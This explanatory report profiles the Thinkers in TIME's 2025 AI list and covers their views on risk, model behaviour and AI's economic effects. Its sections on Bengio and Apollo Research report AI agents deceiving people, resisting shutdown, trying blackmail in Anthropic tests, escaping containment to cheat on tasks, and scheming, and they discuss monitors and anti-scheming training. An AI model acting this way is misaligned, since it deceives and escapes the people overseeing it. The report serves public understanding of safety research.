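# The Thinkers in TIME's 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI

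## How TIME chose the list and who the 2025 Thinkers were

The TIME100 AI is an annual list of the 100 people whom the editors of the American news magazine TIME judge most influential in artificial intelligence. The first edition appeared in September 2023 and the third on 28 August 2025. Its four sections are Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. The fourth edition, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), has the same sections. The 25 Thinkers in the 2025 list included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Google, a pope, an economist, a Hungarian film editor and an anonymous hacker.

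In the September print issue of TIME (2025), editor-in-chief Sam Jacobs explained that the magazine started the list after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made many people aware that AI might compete with humans and overtake them. TIME wanted to show that people would decide where the technology went. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, Jacobs (2023) recalled that the magazine had already run a February cover on generative AI (software that produces text, images or video), a March essay by the safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky that came up in a White House press briefing, and a May cover on whether AI could mean the end of humanity. Days before the May issue went online, hundreds of AI scientists and chief executives had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

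TIME developed the list in a year when it was covering both a boom in AI and fears about the technology, and its editors looked for people involved in each. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the first edition, wanted to include the industry's leaders, outsiders grappling with the ethical questions, and innovators trying to use AI to address social problems.

A few terms are needed to follow these people's arguments. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Several of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary. Tharin Pillay, who profiled the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the 2025 issue, called it a fuzzy term and used it for systems more capable than humans in almost every domain,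 a considerably higher standard. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI, or another stated level of AI, will arrive. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

People who worry about AI have historically fallen into two camps, ethics and safety. AI ethics researchers work on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and exploited labour. AI safety researchers try to make advanced AI do what its makers intend, and test whether it does. Russell told Pillay that the distinction had always been artificial, since both camps want AI systems not to hurt people. But the two have mostly had separate organisations and conferences, and the Thinkers section includes members of both.

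### How the editors chose

TIME's accounts of the process are short. According to the announcement from TIME (2025), editors and reporters spent months researching candidates and asked industry leaders and dozens of expert sources for recommendations. Climate Change AI (2025), a non-profit whose co-founder Priya Donti is one of the Innovators, adds that the staff also reviewed the key AI stories of the past year. The same sentence appears word for word in MIT Jameel Clinic's *Regina Barzilay Named to TIME’s Third Annual List of the TIME100 AI* (2025), so TIME presumably supplied it. The editors then made the final selection themselves. Ayesha Javed oversaw it, and the list page credits six other editors and eleven reporters.

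The number of people TIME considered for the 2025 list is not known. For the first edition, Jacobs said that TIME gathered hundreds of nominations from dozens of sources, narrowed them to 100 names, and interviewed nearly everyone chosen. For the second, TIME (2024) reported that the editors had also consulted people from the previous year's list. Neither practice appears in the 2025 announcement, though the editors may well have kept both. Asking industry leaders and past honorees for names is a sensible way to find candidates in a field that changes this fast, but it probably also favours people they already know.

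TIME publishes no criteria. The announcement, the editor's letter and the list page, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025), contain no scores, ranks or shortlist, and they do not name the experts. TIME's one-line descriptions of who belongs on the list also differ. The announcement describes the honorees as people "building our AI future". The honorees' own press releases describe them as people with "a stake in the future of AI", which is much broader, and the list page says they are reshaping the world "through groundbreaking advances". The list includes a journalist who investigates OpenAI and who has a stake in AI's future but has made no groundbreaking advance in it.

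Sixteen of the 2025 honorees had appeared on an earlier list, whereas 91 of the 2024 honorees were new. At least three of the 16 are Thinkers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was on both earlier lists, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was on the 2024 list. The language researcher Yejin Choi was on the 2023 list, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yejin Choi*.

Changes in influence alone can hardly explain that much turnover. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was a Leader in the 2023 list as printed by the Daily Tribune. He is not one in 2025, but that does not mean he had lost influence. The 2024 account describes a search for "the best new additions", and a preference for new names would produce this pattern. A person's absence from one edition is therefore very weak evidence about their influence. Inclusion is better evidence, but it reflects a judgement about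 that year's news as much as about the person's career.

### What counts as a Thinker

TIME does not define its sections either. The closest thing to a definition of "Thinkers" is in The Asia Business Daily's *TIME Names Two Korean-American Women Among 100 Most Influential People in AI* (2025), which describes them as people who develop the technology and also think about its philosophical, social and ethical direction. That description fits Choi and Joanne Jang of OpenAI, the two women in the headline, but fits others badly. Hartmut Neven leads Google's work on quantum computers, and Miles Congreve designs drugs. TIME's entry for Neven is about a chip, and neither man's entry discusses ethical direction.

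The other sections do have a recognisable character. The Leaders are nearly all founders and chief executives, the Shapers are largely politicians, officials, campaigners and investors, and the Innovators mostly run companies or projects that apply AI to a particular use. But the divisions are loose, and people with near-identical jobs appear in different sections. Mike Krieger, who is in charge of products at Anthropic, is an Innovator, while Josh Woodward, who is in charge of the Gemini app at Google, is a Thinker. Refik Anadol, an Innovator, and Ryoji Ikeda, a Thinker, both make large audiovisual installations out of data. Several people whom most readers would call thinkers are in other sections. Russell, co-author of the field's most-used textbook, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford are both Shapers. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Milagros Miceli among TIME’s 100 Most Influential People in Artificial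 Intelligence* confirms that Miceli, a sociologist who studies the workers behind AI training data, is a Shaper too.

The four sections are also close to equal in size. Leaders has 23 entries, including one shared by Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman of Meta, Innovators has 24, Thinkers has 25, and Shapers has the rest. To keep the sections about even, TIME probably placed some people where there was room. This is a guess, but it would explain Woodward's placement better than any definition of the sections does.

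### The 25 people

The print issue has the complete Thinkers section. It lists 25 names, the same number given in Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV listed in Time magazine’s ‘Most Influential People’* (2025), and each entry is a single person. The positions below are the ones TIME gave in August 2025. Fuller titles for three professors come from Harvard Gazette's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine’s list of 100 Most Influential People* (2025), MIT Media Lab's *Cynthia Breazeal named to Time100 AI 2025 List* (2025) and the Jameel Clinic's release on Barzilay.

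| Name | Post and institution, August 2025 | Field | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Dean | Chief scientist, Google | Large-scale computing; co-leads the Gemini models | Frontier lab |
| Kyle Fish | Model welfare lead, Anthropic | Whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status | Frontier lab |
| Joanne Jang | Head of model behavior, OpenAI | How ChatGPT behaves and what it refuses | Frontier lab |
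| Jared Kaplan | Co-founder and chief scientist, Anthropic | Measuring the dangers of new models; release rules | Frontier lab |
| Hartmut Neven | Founder and lead, Google Quantum AI | Quantum computing | Frontier lab |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Research priorities; reasoning models | Frontier lab |
| Josh Woodward | Vice-president, Google Labs and Gemini | Turning research into products | Frontier lab |
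| Regina Barzilay | Professor, MIT; AI faculty lead, Jameel Clinic | Predicting disease with machine learning | University |
| Cynthia Breazeal | Professor and dean for digital learning, MIT | Social robots; AI literacy for schools | University |
| Yejin Choi | Professor, Stanford University | Common sense in AI; small language models | University |
| Anton Korinek | Professor, University of Virginia | Economics of AGI | University |
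| Paola Ricaurte Quijano | Professor, Tecnológico de Monterrey | Decolonial and feminist approaches to AI | University |
| Benjamin Rosman | Founding director, MIND Institute, University of the Witwatersrand | Artificial and natural intelligence | University |
| Latanya Sweeney | Daniel Paul Professor of Government and Technology, Harvard University | Data privacy; public-interest technology | University |
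| Xue Lan | Dean, Tsinghua University | AI safety policy in China | University |
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-president and scientific director, LawZero | Safer, non-agentic AI | Other |
| Miles Congreve | Chief scientific officer, Isomorphic Labs | Drug design with AI | Other |
| Karen Hao | Author | Journalism on OpenAI and the AI industry | Other |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive, Apollo Research | Testing AI models for deception | Other |
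| Ryoji Ikeda | Artist | Sound and light made from scientific data | Other |
| David Jancso | Film editor | AI voice tools in film (*The Brutalist*) | Other |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Chief AI scientist, AI Now Institute | Military AI; safety standards | Other |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Co-founder, AI Futures Project | Forecasting advanced AI | Other |
| Pope Leo XIV | Head of the Catholic Church | AI, ethics and human dignity | Other |
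| Pliny the Liberator | Independent hacker | Jailbreaking, or getting models to break their rules | Other |

Eight of the 25 Thinkers work at universities, seven at frontier labs and ten elsewhere. Of those ten, Bengio, Hobbhahn, Khlaaf and Kokotajlo belong to small research organisations that focus on AI's dangers or its effects on society. Hao, Ikeda, Jancso and Pliny are listed without an institution. The other two are from a drug company and the Catholic Church.

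A few of these people could be sorted differently. Neven counts as frontier-lab staff only because he works at Google. The table puts Congreve's employer, Isomorphic Labs, under "other", but it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Counting him, Alphabet has four Thinkers, more than any other employer. Bengio could be grouped with the academics, since he has spent most of his career as a professor in Montreal. However these people are sorted, roughly a third of the Thinkers work at companies, a third at universities and a third elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have two Thinkers each. Meta, xAI and the Chinese AI companies have none, although Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng are all on the list as Leaders.

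Of the 21 people affiliated with an institution, 14 work for an American one. The other seven work for institutions in Britain, Canada, China, Mexico, South Africa and the Vatican.

Safety and ethics researchers are a minority of the section. Bengio, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo study whether advanced AI will escape control or deceive its makers. Ricaurte Quijano and Sweeney are ethics researchers. Khlaaf is harder to classify. She argues that the makers of military AI are replacing proven safety evaluations with vague promises, which is a concern about present systems expressed in the language of safety engineering. Kaplan and Jang work on some of the same problems at companies that also build and sell the models. Most of the others are in the section for different work, such as a product, a chip, a curriculum or a film.

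Each section of TIME's list opens with one long profile. The Thinkers section opens with Harry Booth's two-page piece on Jang, which includes an interview from July. The other 24 Thinkers get one paragraph each. Four reporters (Booth, Pillay, Billy Perrigo and Andrew R. Chow) wrote 22 of the 25 entries. A paragraph is enough to say what someone did that year, but it rarely explains why TIME chose that person over a colleague.

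### Sponsors, partners and the owner

TIME sells sponsorship around the list, and executives from some of the sponsors are on it. The announcement advertised the TIME100 Impact Dinner in San Francisco on 13 October 2025, with PepsiCo as its premier partner and Cognizant, General Catalyst and Qualcomm as signature partners. Ravi Kumar S, who runs the IT services company Cognizant, and Cristiano Amon, who runs the chip designer Qualcomm, are both on the list as Leaders. None of the four sponsors employs a Thinker.

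TIME's ties to the Thinkers come from its technology deals and its ownership. Marc and Lynne Benioff own the magazine, and Marc Benioff is also chief executive of the software company Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic. OpenAI has a licensing and technology agreement that gives it access to TIME's archives, as TIME disclosed under a profile in the 2024 edition. The 2025 print issue uses footnotes to mark OpenAI and Google because TIME has a partnership or agreement with them, and Anthropic because of Salesforce's investment. All seven Thinkers from frontier labs work for a company marked with a footnote. In his letter, Jacobs credited partnerships with companies like OpenAI with helping to make TIME one of the most cited sources on ChatGPT.

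A tie alone does not show that anyone influenced the choice. Any list of important people in AI would include staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the same companies a magazine would most want a deal with, so the overlap would exist even if the editors had never heard of the contracts. The entries also don't read like favours. Jang's profile discusses at length a ChatGPT update that flattered users, which OpenAI released even though its own expert testers were uneasy about it. Hao is on the list for a book in which she accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of many ethical compromises.

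Cognizant and Qualcomm are harder cases because a reasonable editor could have left out either one. In 2023 Jacobs wrote that TIME had disclosed its owners' and Salesforce's AI investments where they were relevant, and the footnotes continue that practice. But TIME's accounts of how it chose the list do not describe a rule that keeps sponsors and owners out of the selection. Without criteria or a shortlist, readers cannot check whether Kumar or Amon took a place that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

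## What the AI scientists and company staff say about risk, timelines and safety

The Thinkers who build or study AI models disagree about which problem matters most. Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn worry about AI that deceives people, Joanne Jang about rules that are too strict, and Yejin Choi about a few companies owning the best models. Kyle Fish studies whether the models themselves could suffer. Several others are on the list for work that has little to do with safety.

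### Bengio's plan for AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio is the most-cited living scientist in any field, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing. In 2023 he decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, a biography from LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025. He wrote at the time of the launch that LawZero's approach could speed up science and guard against the dangers of AI agents.

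An agent is an AI system that acts on its own toward a goal, for example by booking flights or by writing and running code. Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 why he fears agents (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Companies train models to achieve results, and a model that is good at this may pick up goals its makers never chose, learn to mislead people where that helps, and resist shutdown, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. Anthropic had already found that in some test scenarios its model Claude would try to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were artificial, so they are better evidence that a model can behave this way than of how often it would.

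Bengio's alternative, which he calls Scientist AI, would predict and explain but pursue nothing. It is meant to work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers prepare the training data so that each statement carries its context. "The earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote that the earth is flat. The record is true, and it commits the system to nothing about the shape of the earth.
2. They train a model, the Predictor, to estimate how probable any statement is, given the data. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would assign. For a statement $s$ and data $D$, this is $P(s \mid D) = \sum_T P(s \mid T)\,P(T \mid D)$, an average over every theory $T$ that might explain the data, with more weight on the theories the data support.
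3. A user asks a question and gets a probability, with the reasoning behind it. Nobody rewards the model for pleasing the user, or for what the user does next.
4. An operator can use the Predictor to check somebody else's agent. Before the agent acts, the Predictor estimates the chance of serious harm, and the operator blocks the action if the chance is above a set limit.

The argument that the Predictor is safe depends on how it learns. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, but the Predictor's correct answer depends only on the data, so training never favours an answer slanted to bring about some result. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors make this argument formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and conclude that such a system can honestly predict agents and the consequences of their actions without being an agent itself. But a real network would only approximate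 the posterior, and its errors might still combine to make it behave as if it had a goal.

Bengio told Fortune that this work had raised his optimism "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Now he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He gave no date for AGI, but he expected a solution in "a reasonable number of years", perhaps before the companies' agents become powerful enough to cause terrible problems. He also admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk share his confidence.

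Companies may not adopt a Scientist AI, because they want agents that do work that would otherwise need employees, and a system that only answers questions does much less of it. At Davos in 2025, Bengio said that agents are where companies "can make the fast buck", and he called the pressure to automate "irresistible". A Scientist AI could also easily be turned into an agent. Even if its Predictor does not pursue goals, someone could build a system that does by asking the Predictor which action would most probably achieve a goal, taking that action, feeding in the result and asking again.

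Bengio accepts part of this. He expects people to build more capable systems on top of the Predictor, and he argues that an honest core would let them audit and constrain those systems. He relies on governance to guard against misuse. LawZero's board, whose members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, is supposed to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research without creating "a tool of domination". Governance can limit what LawZero releases, but it can't stop a company from building on published papers. His reply to the competition problem seems strongest for the fourth step, because a company that added the check could keep its agents and would lose only some computing time and the actions the check blocked.

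Yoshua Bengio's later writing in 2026 is much darker. On his website, he describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. In TIME, he called a cyber incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a turning point. In the Financial Times, he called it a "dangerous myth" that such incidents are only security problems that developers could solve by repairing the sandboxes (closed environments) in which they train agents. If training for results causes the behaviour, a better sandbox won't remove the cause. He also took the case to the UN Security Council, and in an article for the publication Transformer he urged people who prioritise safety to leave frontier labs. These pieces are about companies that have not waited for the technical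 fix he was optimistic about in January.

### Testing agents for deception

Marius Hobbhahn looks for scheming, which means an AI covertly pursuing goals that its makers did not intend. Bengio wants to make this behaviour impossible. In Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, Hobbhahn describes his company, Apollo Research, as a safety startup focused on the risks of scheming. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others before release. Its results appear in the developers' safety reports on models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released since TIME published the list.

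Apollo has also tested a way to reduce scheming, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published with OpenAI in September 2025. The researchers taught models rules against covert action and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions across the tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

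Apollo now sells Watcher, which monitors coding agents and treats each one as untrusted. Companies are far more likely to adopt this approach than Scientist AI because it doesn't require them to change what they build. But the monitor has to detect deception by systems that keep getting better at it. Apollo also depends on the labs for access to the models it evaluates, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

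### Jang and what ChatGPT should refuse

As head of model behavior at OpenAI, Joanne Jang led the team that decided what the company's models should allow. One problem she faced was that ChatGPT refused too much. During early testing, she saw it repeatedly refuse even simple questions, The Asia Business Daily reported. Her team's main product is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook for model behaviour first released in 2024. Its first general principle is to maximise helpfulness and freedom for users as far as this is safe and feasible. OpenAI ranks the rules by who may change them. Some apply regardless of what anyone asks, while developers and users can adjust those at the lowest level, called guidelines.

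In March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, Jang published a personal essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm. ChatGPT could now depict public figures, though they could opt out. She argued partly from humility, saying that staff easily imagine how people might abuse a tool but rarely imagine the good uses that a refusal would block. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, linked to the essay and highlighted her statement that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

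OpenAI takes a similar approach to political questions. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, it promises objectivity by default and says ChatGPT should help users explore several perspectives. One test case was whether to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a trans Olympian, if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Google's chatbot had said no, but OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to reason its way to yes, The Verge reported. Jang told the outlet that no single set of behaviour standards would please everyone.

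OpenAI's staff remain the arbiters despite her position, because they still decide what counts as real-world harm and set the defaults, which most users never change. Loosening restrictions first and adapting later also means that someone may be hurt before the company learns anything. That person may not be the user, since a fake image can harm the person it depicts, who never agreed to take that risk.

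Giving users what they want can harm the users too. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* describes sycophancy as models agreeing with people and reinforcing their beliefs, even unhealthy ones. Jang's team was responsible for reducing it, and the flattering update discussed in her TIME profile shows how hard that was. Her critics can accept that adults should choose what to create and still doubt that people's immediate approval is a good guide to what helps them.

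In September 2025 OpenAI moved the model behavior team under Max Schwarzer, who leads post-training, the stage where a company shapes a trained model's behavior. Joanne Jang started OAI Labs, a group inventing new ways for people to work with AI. PrometheusRoot's *Joanne Jang* lists a 2026 podcast episode whose title mentions her departure from OpenAI. In her essay on image policy, Jang gives no date for AGI and no view on catastrophic risk.

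### Fish and the welfare of models

OpenAI and Anthropic have handled the question of AI consciousness differently. In The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, Jang explains that people have always attributed human traits to objects such as cars and robot vacuum cleaners. ChatGPT strengthens this habit because it replies, mirrors the user's tone and remembers what they said earlier. OpenAI declined to say whether the model is conscious and called this the more responsible course.

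Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to investigate the welfare of AI systems. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him in August 2025, called him the first full-time employee at a major AI company to focus on the subject. Fish put the chance that current models have some form of conscious experience at roughly 20%. One argument he discussed starts from the fact that language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). To do that very well, a model may need a rich understanding of the world that produced the text. This argument gives more reason to think that models understand the world than that they have feelings, and a critic could accept the first claim without accepting the second.

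Some critics think researchers know so little about AI consciousness that welfare tests are pointless. Fish replies that better tests will take years to develop and that someone has to start. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) calls the question open and difficult, but says it should be addressed now because models can plan, communicate and pursue goals. Fish also says that caring about models' welfare need not conflict with keeping people safe from them. The two could conflict, though, if concern for a model made a company slower to shut it down.

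### Choi and small language models

Yejin Choi worries that only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models, so those companies control what the models do and who may examine them. She told Bill Gates in an earlier conversation that AI had become a "black box" and that power was concentrating in certain companies, according to The Asia Business Daily. She proposes small language models, which cost less to train and run. A university or hospital could run one on its own machines and study or alter it without anyone's permission.

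Small models are usually worse at reasoning than large ones, and Choi is trying to close the gap. She worked on OpenThoughts, an open dataset for training small models, and developed ways to distil large models into small ones, as Stanford University's *Catalyzing Discovery* describes. In distillation, a large "teacher" model answers many questions, and researchers train a small "student" model on the answers. The student learns much of the teacher's skill despite being much smaller. Choi ultimately wants models to learn more like humans do. She points out that someone who learned to drive in San Francisco can drive in Oklahoma without first studying millions of examples of Oklahoma roads.

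For now, distillation limits how much independence small models can offer, because the student model learns from a teacher model that a big company has usually paid for. That company can restrict access to the teacher or forbid others to train on its answers. Any technique that makes a small model reason better may also improve a large one, so the gap could remain as both improve. Choi's own jobs reflect this dependence, since she also leads AI research at Nvidia, whose chips the biggest labs buy.

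Even so, a small model can be useful without matching the best one, and for many jobs a cheap model that people can inspect is the better choice. But Choi hopes that small models will reason as well as large ones, and at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, she set out to challenge the belief that "more is more", The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford’s most influential AI figures of 2025* (2026) reported. Her argument about power doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and neither Stanford article gives a date for AGI or reports a view on catastrophic risk.

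### Barzilay and the others who apply AI

Regina Barzilay uses machine learning to predict disease. When she had breast cancer in 2014, her doctors often answered her questions about treatments by describing how participants in clinical trials had fared, and she could learn little about her own case from this. MIT Jameel Clinic's *TIME100 AI 2025* (2025) quotes her conclusion that reducing this kind of uncertainty is "what machine learning is about". Her tools include Mirai for breast cancer and Sybil for lung cancer, which estimate a patient's risk up to six years ahead, according to Community Jameel's *Jameel Clinic AI faculty lead Regina Barzilay named one of 10*.

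In *Sybil* (2023), Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues, including Barzilay, tested their lung cancer model on scans from a large American screening trial. Given one patient who would be diagnosed with cancer within a year and one who would not, Sybil ranked the first as higher-risk about 92% of the time. Over six years, the comparable figure was about 75%. MIT CSAIL's *TIME names Regina Barzilay one of the most influential people in AI* (2025) notes that TIME also recognised her work on flu. None of these accounts includes a timeline for AGI or a view on catastrophic risk.

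Cynthia Breazeal, who builds social robots and directs the AI education programme MIT RAISE, wants to teach children what the programme calls "eyes-wide-open optimism", which means appreciating what AI can do while understanding its limits and social effects (MIT RAISE, 2025). *Informatics alumnus named in TIME Magazine’s 2025 list* (University of Edinburgh School of Informatics, 2025) covers Benjamin Rosman's career but not his views on risk. Jeffrey Dean, Hartmut Neven and Josh Woodward of Google and the drug designer Miles Congreve are also known mainly for what they build.

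### How soon

The Thinkers who have given dates mostly expect very large changes within a few years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a company livestream in October 2025 that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be less than a decade away. On the same livestream, OpenAI set goals of having an AI research assistant at an intern's level by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told the Guardian in December 2025 that sometime between 2027 and 2030, people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He thought this could bring enormous benefits or be the moment when people lose control. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027.

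Pachocki and Kaplan know what their companies have not yet released, so their predicted dates deserve attention. But their companies raise money on the expectation of rapid progress. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has no AI product to sell, gives similar dates, which is some evidence that company interest does not fully explain the predictions.

### Where they disagree

The scientists and company staff disagree most deeply about whether to build powerful agents at all. OpenAI's automated researcher would be such an agent, and it would work on the technology that Bengio most wants to keep under control. Hobbhahn accepts that companies will build agents and tries to catch the dangerous ones, while Bengio thinks the danger comes from the way companies train agents.

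They also disagree about where to work. Kaplan and Fish study the risks while working at Anthropic. Bengio told Fortune that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He called this "motivated cognition", reasoning that protects a person's self-image, and said he had once done the same. A lab employee could answer that outside critics have not slowed AI development, and that someone careful should be present when the labs make decisions.

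Fish wants companies to prepare for the possibility that their models deserve moral consideration. Bengio told the Guardian in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would be a huge mistake, because people must remain able to shut them down.

Choi and Bengio both fear concentrated power, but their remedies conflict. Choi wants to give capable models to as many people as possible. Bengio worries that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands, and nobody can take back a model once it has been released for anyone to download.

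## What the economist, the pope and the social researchers say about AI's effects on people

Anton Korinek and Pope Leo XIV both compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, studies what would happen to wages if machines could do almost every job. Leo is concerned about the dignity of the people who do those jobs now. The educators, social researchers and artists among the Thinkers mostly work on narrower subjects, such as what children understand about AI or how easily a stranger can identify the patient from an anonymous medical record.

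Perez reports in *UVA Darden's Anton Korinek Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People* that Korinek said "We are not prepared" after TIME published the list. Machines overtook people in physical strength two centuries ago. If AI overtakes them in thinking too, he argues, there will be little that machines can't do. He expects breakthroughs in medicine and science, but says the worst case is mass impoverishment, which he calls both an economic and a moral failure.

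### How wages can rise and then collapse

Korinek's best-known model, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), splits all human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. The ranking often differs from how hard people find the tasks. Adding up a spreadsheet takes almost no computation, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a great deal. As computing power grows, machines can do more of the tasks, starting with those that need the least.

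A made-up economy with ten equally important tasks shows how the model works. Its output $Y$ is

$$Y = \left[\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $y_i$ is the amount of work on task $i$ and $\sigma$ measures how well one task can replace another. Korinek and Suh assume that $\sigma$ is below 1, so a surplus of typing can't make up for a shortage of nursing. Suppose that $\sigma$ is one half, that the economy has enough machines to do the work of four whole workforces, and that output and the wage both start at 1. The formula then gives:

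| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |

Automation helps workers at first. Machines do plenty of the easy tasks, so the hard tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, and employers pay more for them. But workers who lose a task to a machine move to the tasks that remain. Once machines can do eight of ten tasks, so many people are available for the other two that human work is no longer scarce, and wages collapse to what a machine would earn.

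Investment can push the wage back up. If there were enough machines to do the work of nine workforces instead of four, the wage with eight tasks automated would be 3.24, because the extra machine output has to be combined with human work. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. The race ends when machines can do all ten tasks, because the wage is then 1 however many machines there are.

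Future wages depend a lot on whether the list of tasks has an end. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also consider a list that ends, because a human brain can only do a finite amount of computation. Society could still reserve some jobs for people after machines can do them, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

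In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Korinek review a wider range of models and conclude that full automation could raise or lower wages, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger output. They are more confident that workers' share would fall. The wage collapse in the 2024 model therefore depends more on that model's particular assumptions than the falling share does.

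### Korinek's scenarios and their dates

The 2024 paper has four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each period but never all of them, and wages rise about as they have over the past century. Two scenarios end in AGI, which the paper defines as AI that can perform every task humans can. AGI arrives within 20 years in the "baseline" scenario and within five in the "aggressive" one. Growth is about ten times faster than under business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large batch of office work but many harder tasks remain, so wages collapse and later recover as investment catches up.

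Korinek took the dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, which means between 2028 and 2043. Korinek used the same two AGI scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). The model can't test these dates, because it takes the speed of AI progress as given.

His newer scenarios, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), cover a shorter period and model the American economy up to 2030. They wrote the paper at Anthropic, where Korinek now heads research on transformative AI, according to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. He joined the company's economic advisory council in June 2025, two months before TIME listed him as a professor. The paper allows for both AI that helps a worker do a task and AI that replaces the worker.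 Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* gives the example of a nurse, whose job includes tasks AI doesn't affect, tasks it assists with, tasks it takes over and new tasks it creates. The GDP figures below come from Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*.

| Scenario | US GDP, January 2030 | Effect on work by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $33.56 trillion | None |
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | Unemployment rises by a tenth of a point |
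| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | Employment in cognitive work falls by 4% |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, still well short of full automation, and GDP grows by 15% a year. Korinek and his co-authors also surveyed American adults, and the median respondent's expectations matched the substantial scenario. These expectations are weak evidence about what AI will do.

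Korinek told Cole in September 2026 that if people fully automate AI research, there may be "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years". He did not say when that automation would happen. If OpenAI met its March 2028 goal for an automated researcher and Korinek's fastest case held, the explosion would come by about 2031. Korinek and Trammell are more cautious in their survey. They find that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it without automated production.

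In slides for a talk, Korinek lists signs that would show such a take-off had begun. Science outside AI would advance rapidly and the price of cognitive work would fall toward zero. Robots that build more robots would then make physical work cheaper too. He concedes that growth, productivity and unemployment figures don't yet show an effect from AI.

Other economists expect far less. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches 18% a year, with the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years. At 18% a year, an economy doubles in a little over four years. The two disagree first about which work AI can do. AI has become much more capable since Acemoglu made his projection in 2024, which makes his low estimate harder to defend, though it is still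 consistent with national statistics.

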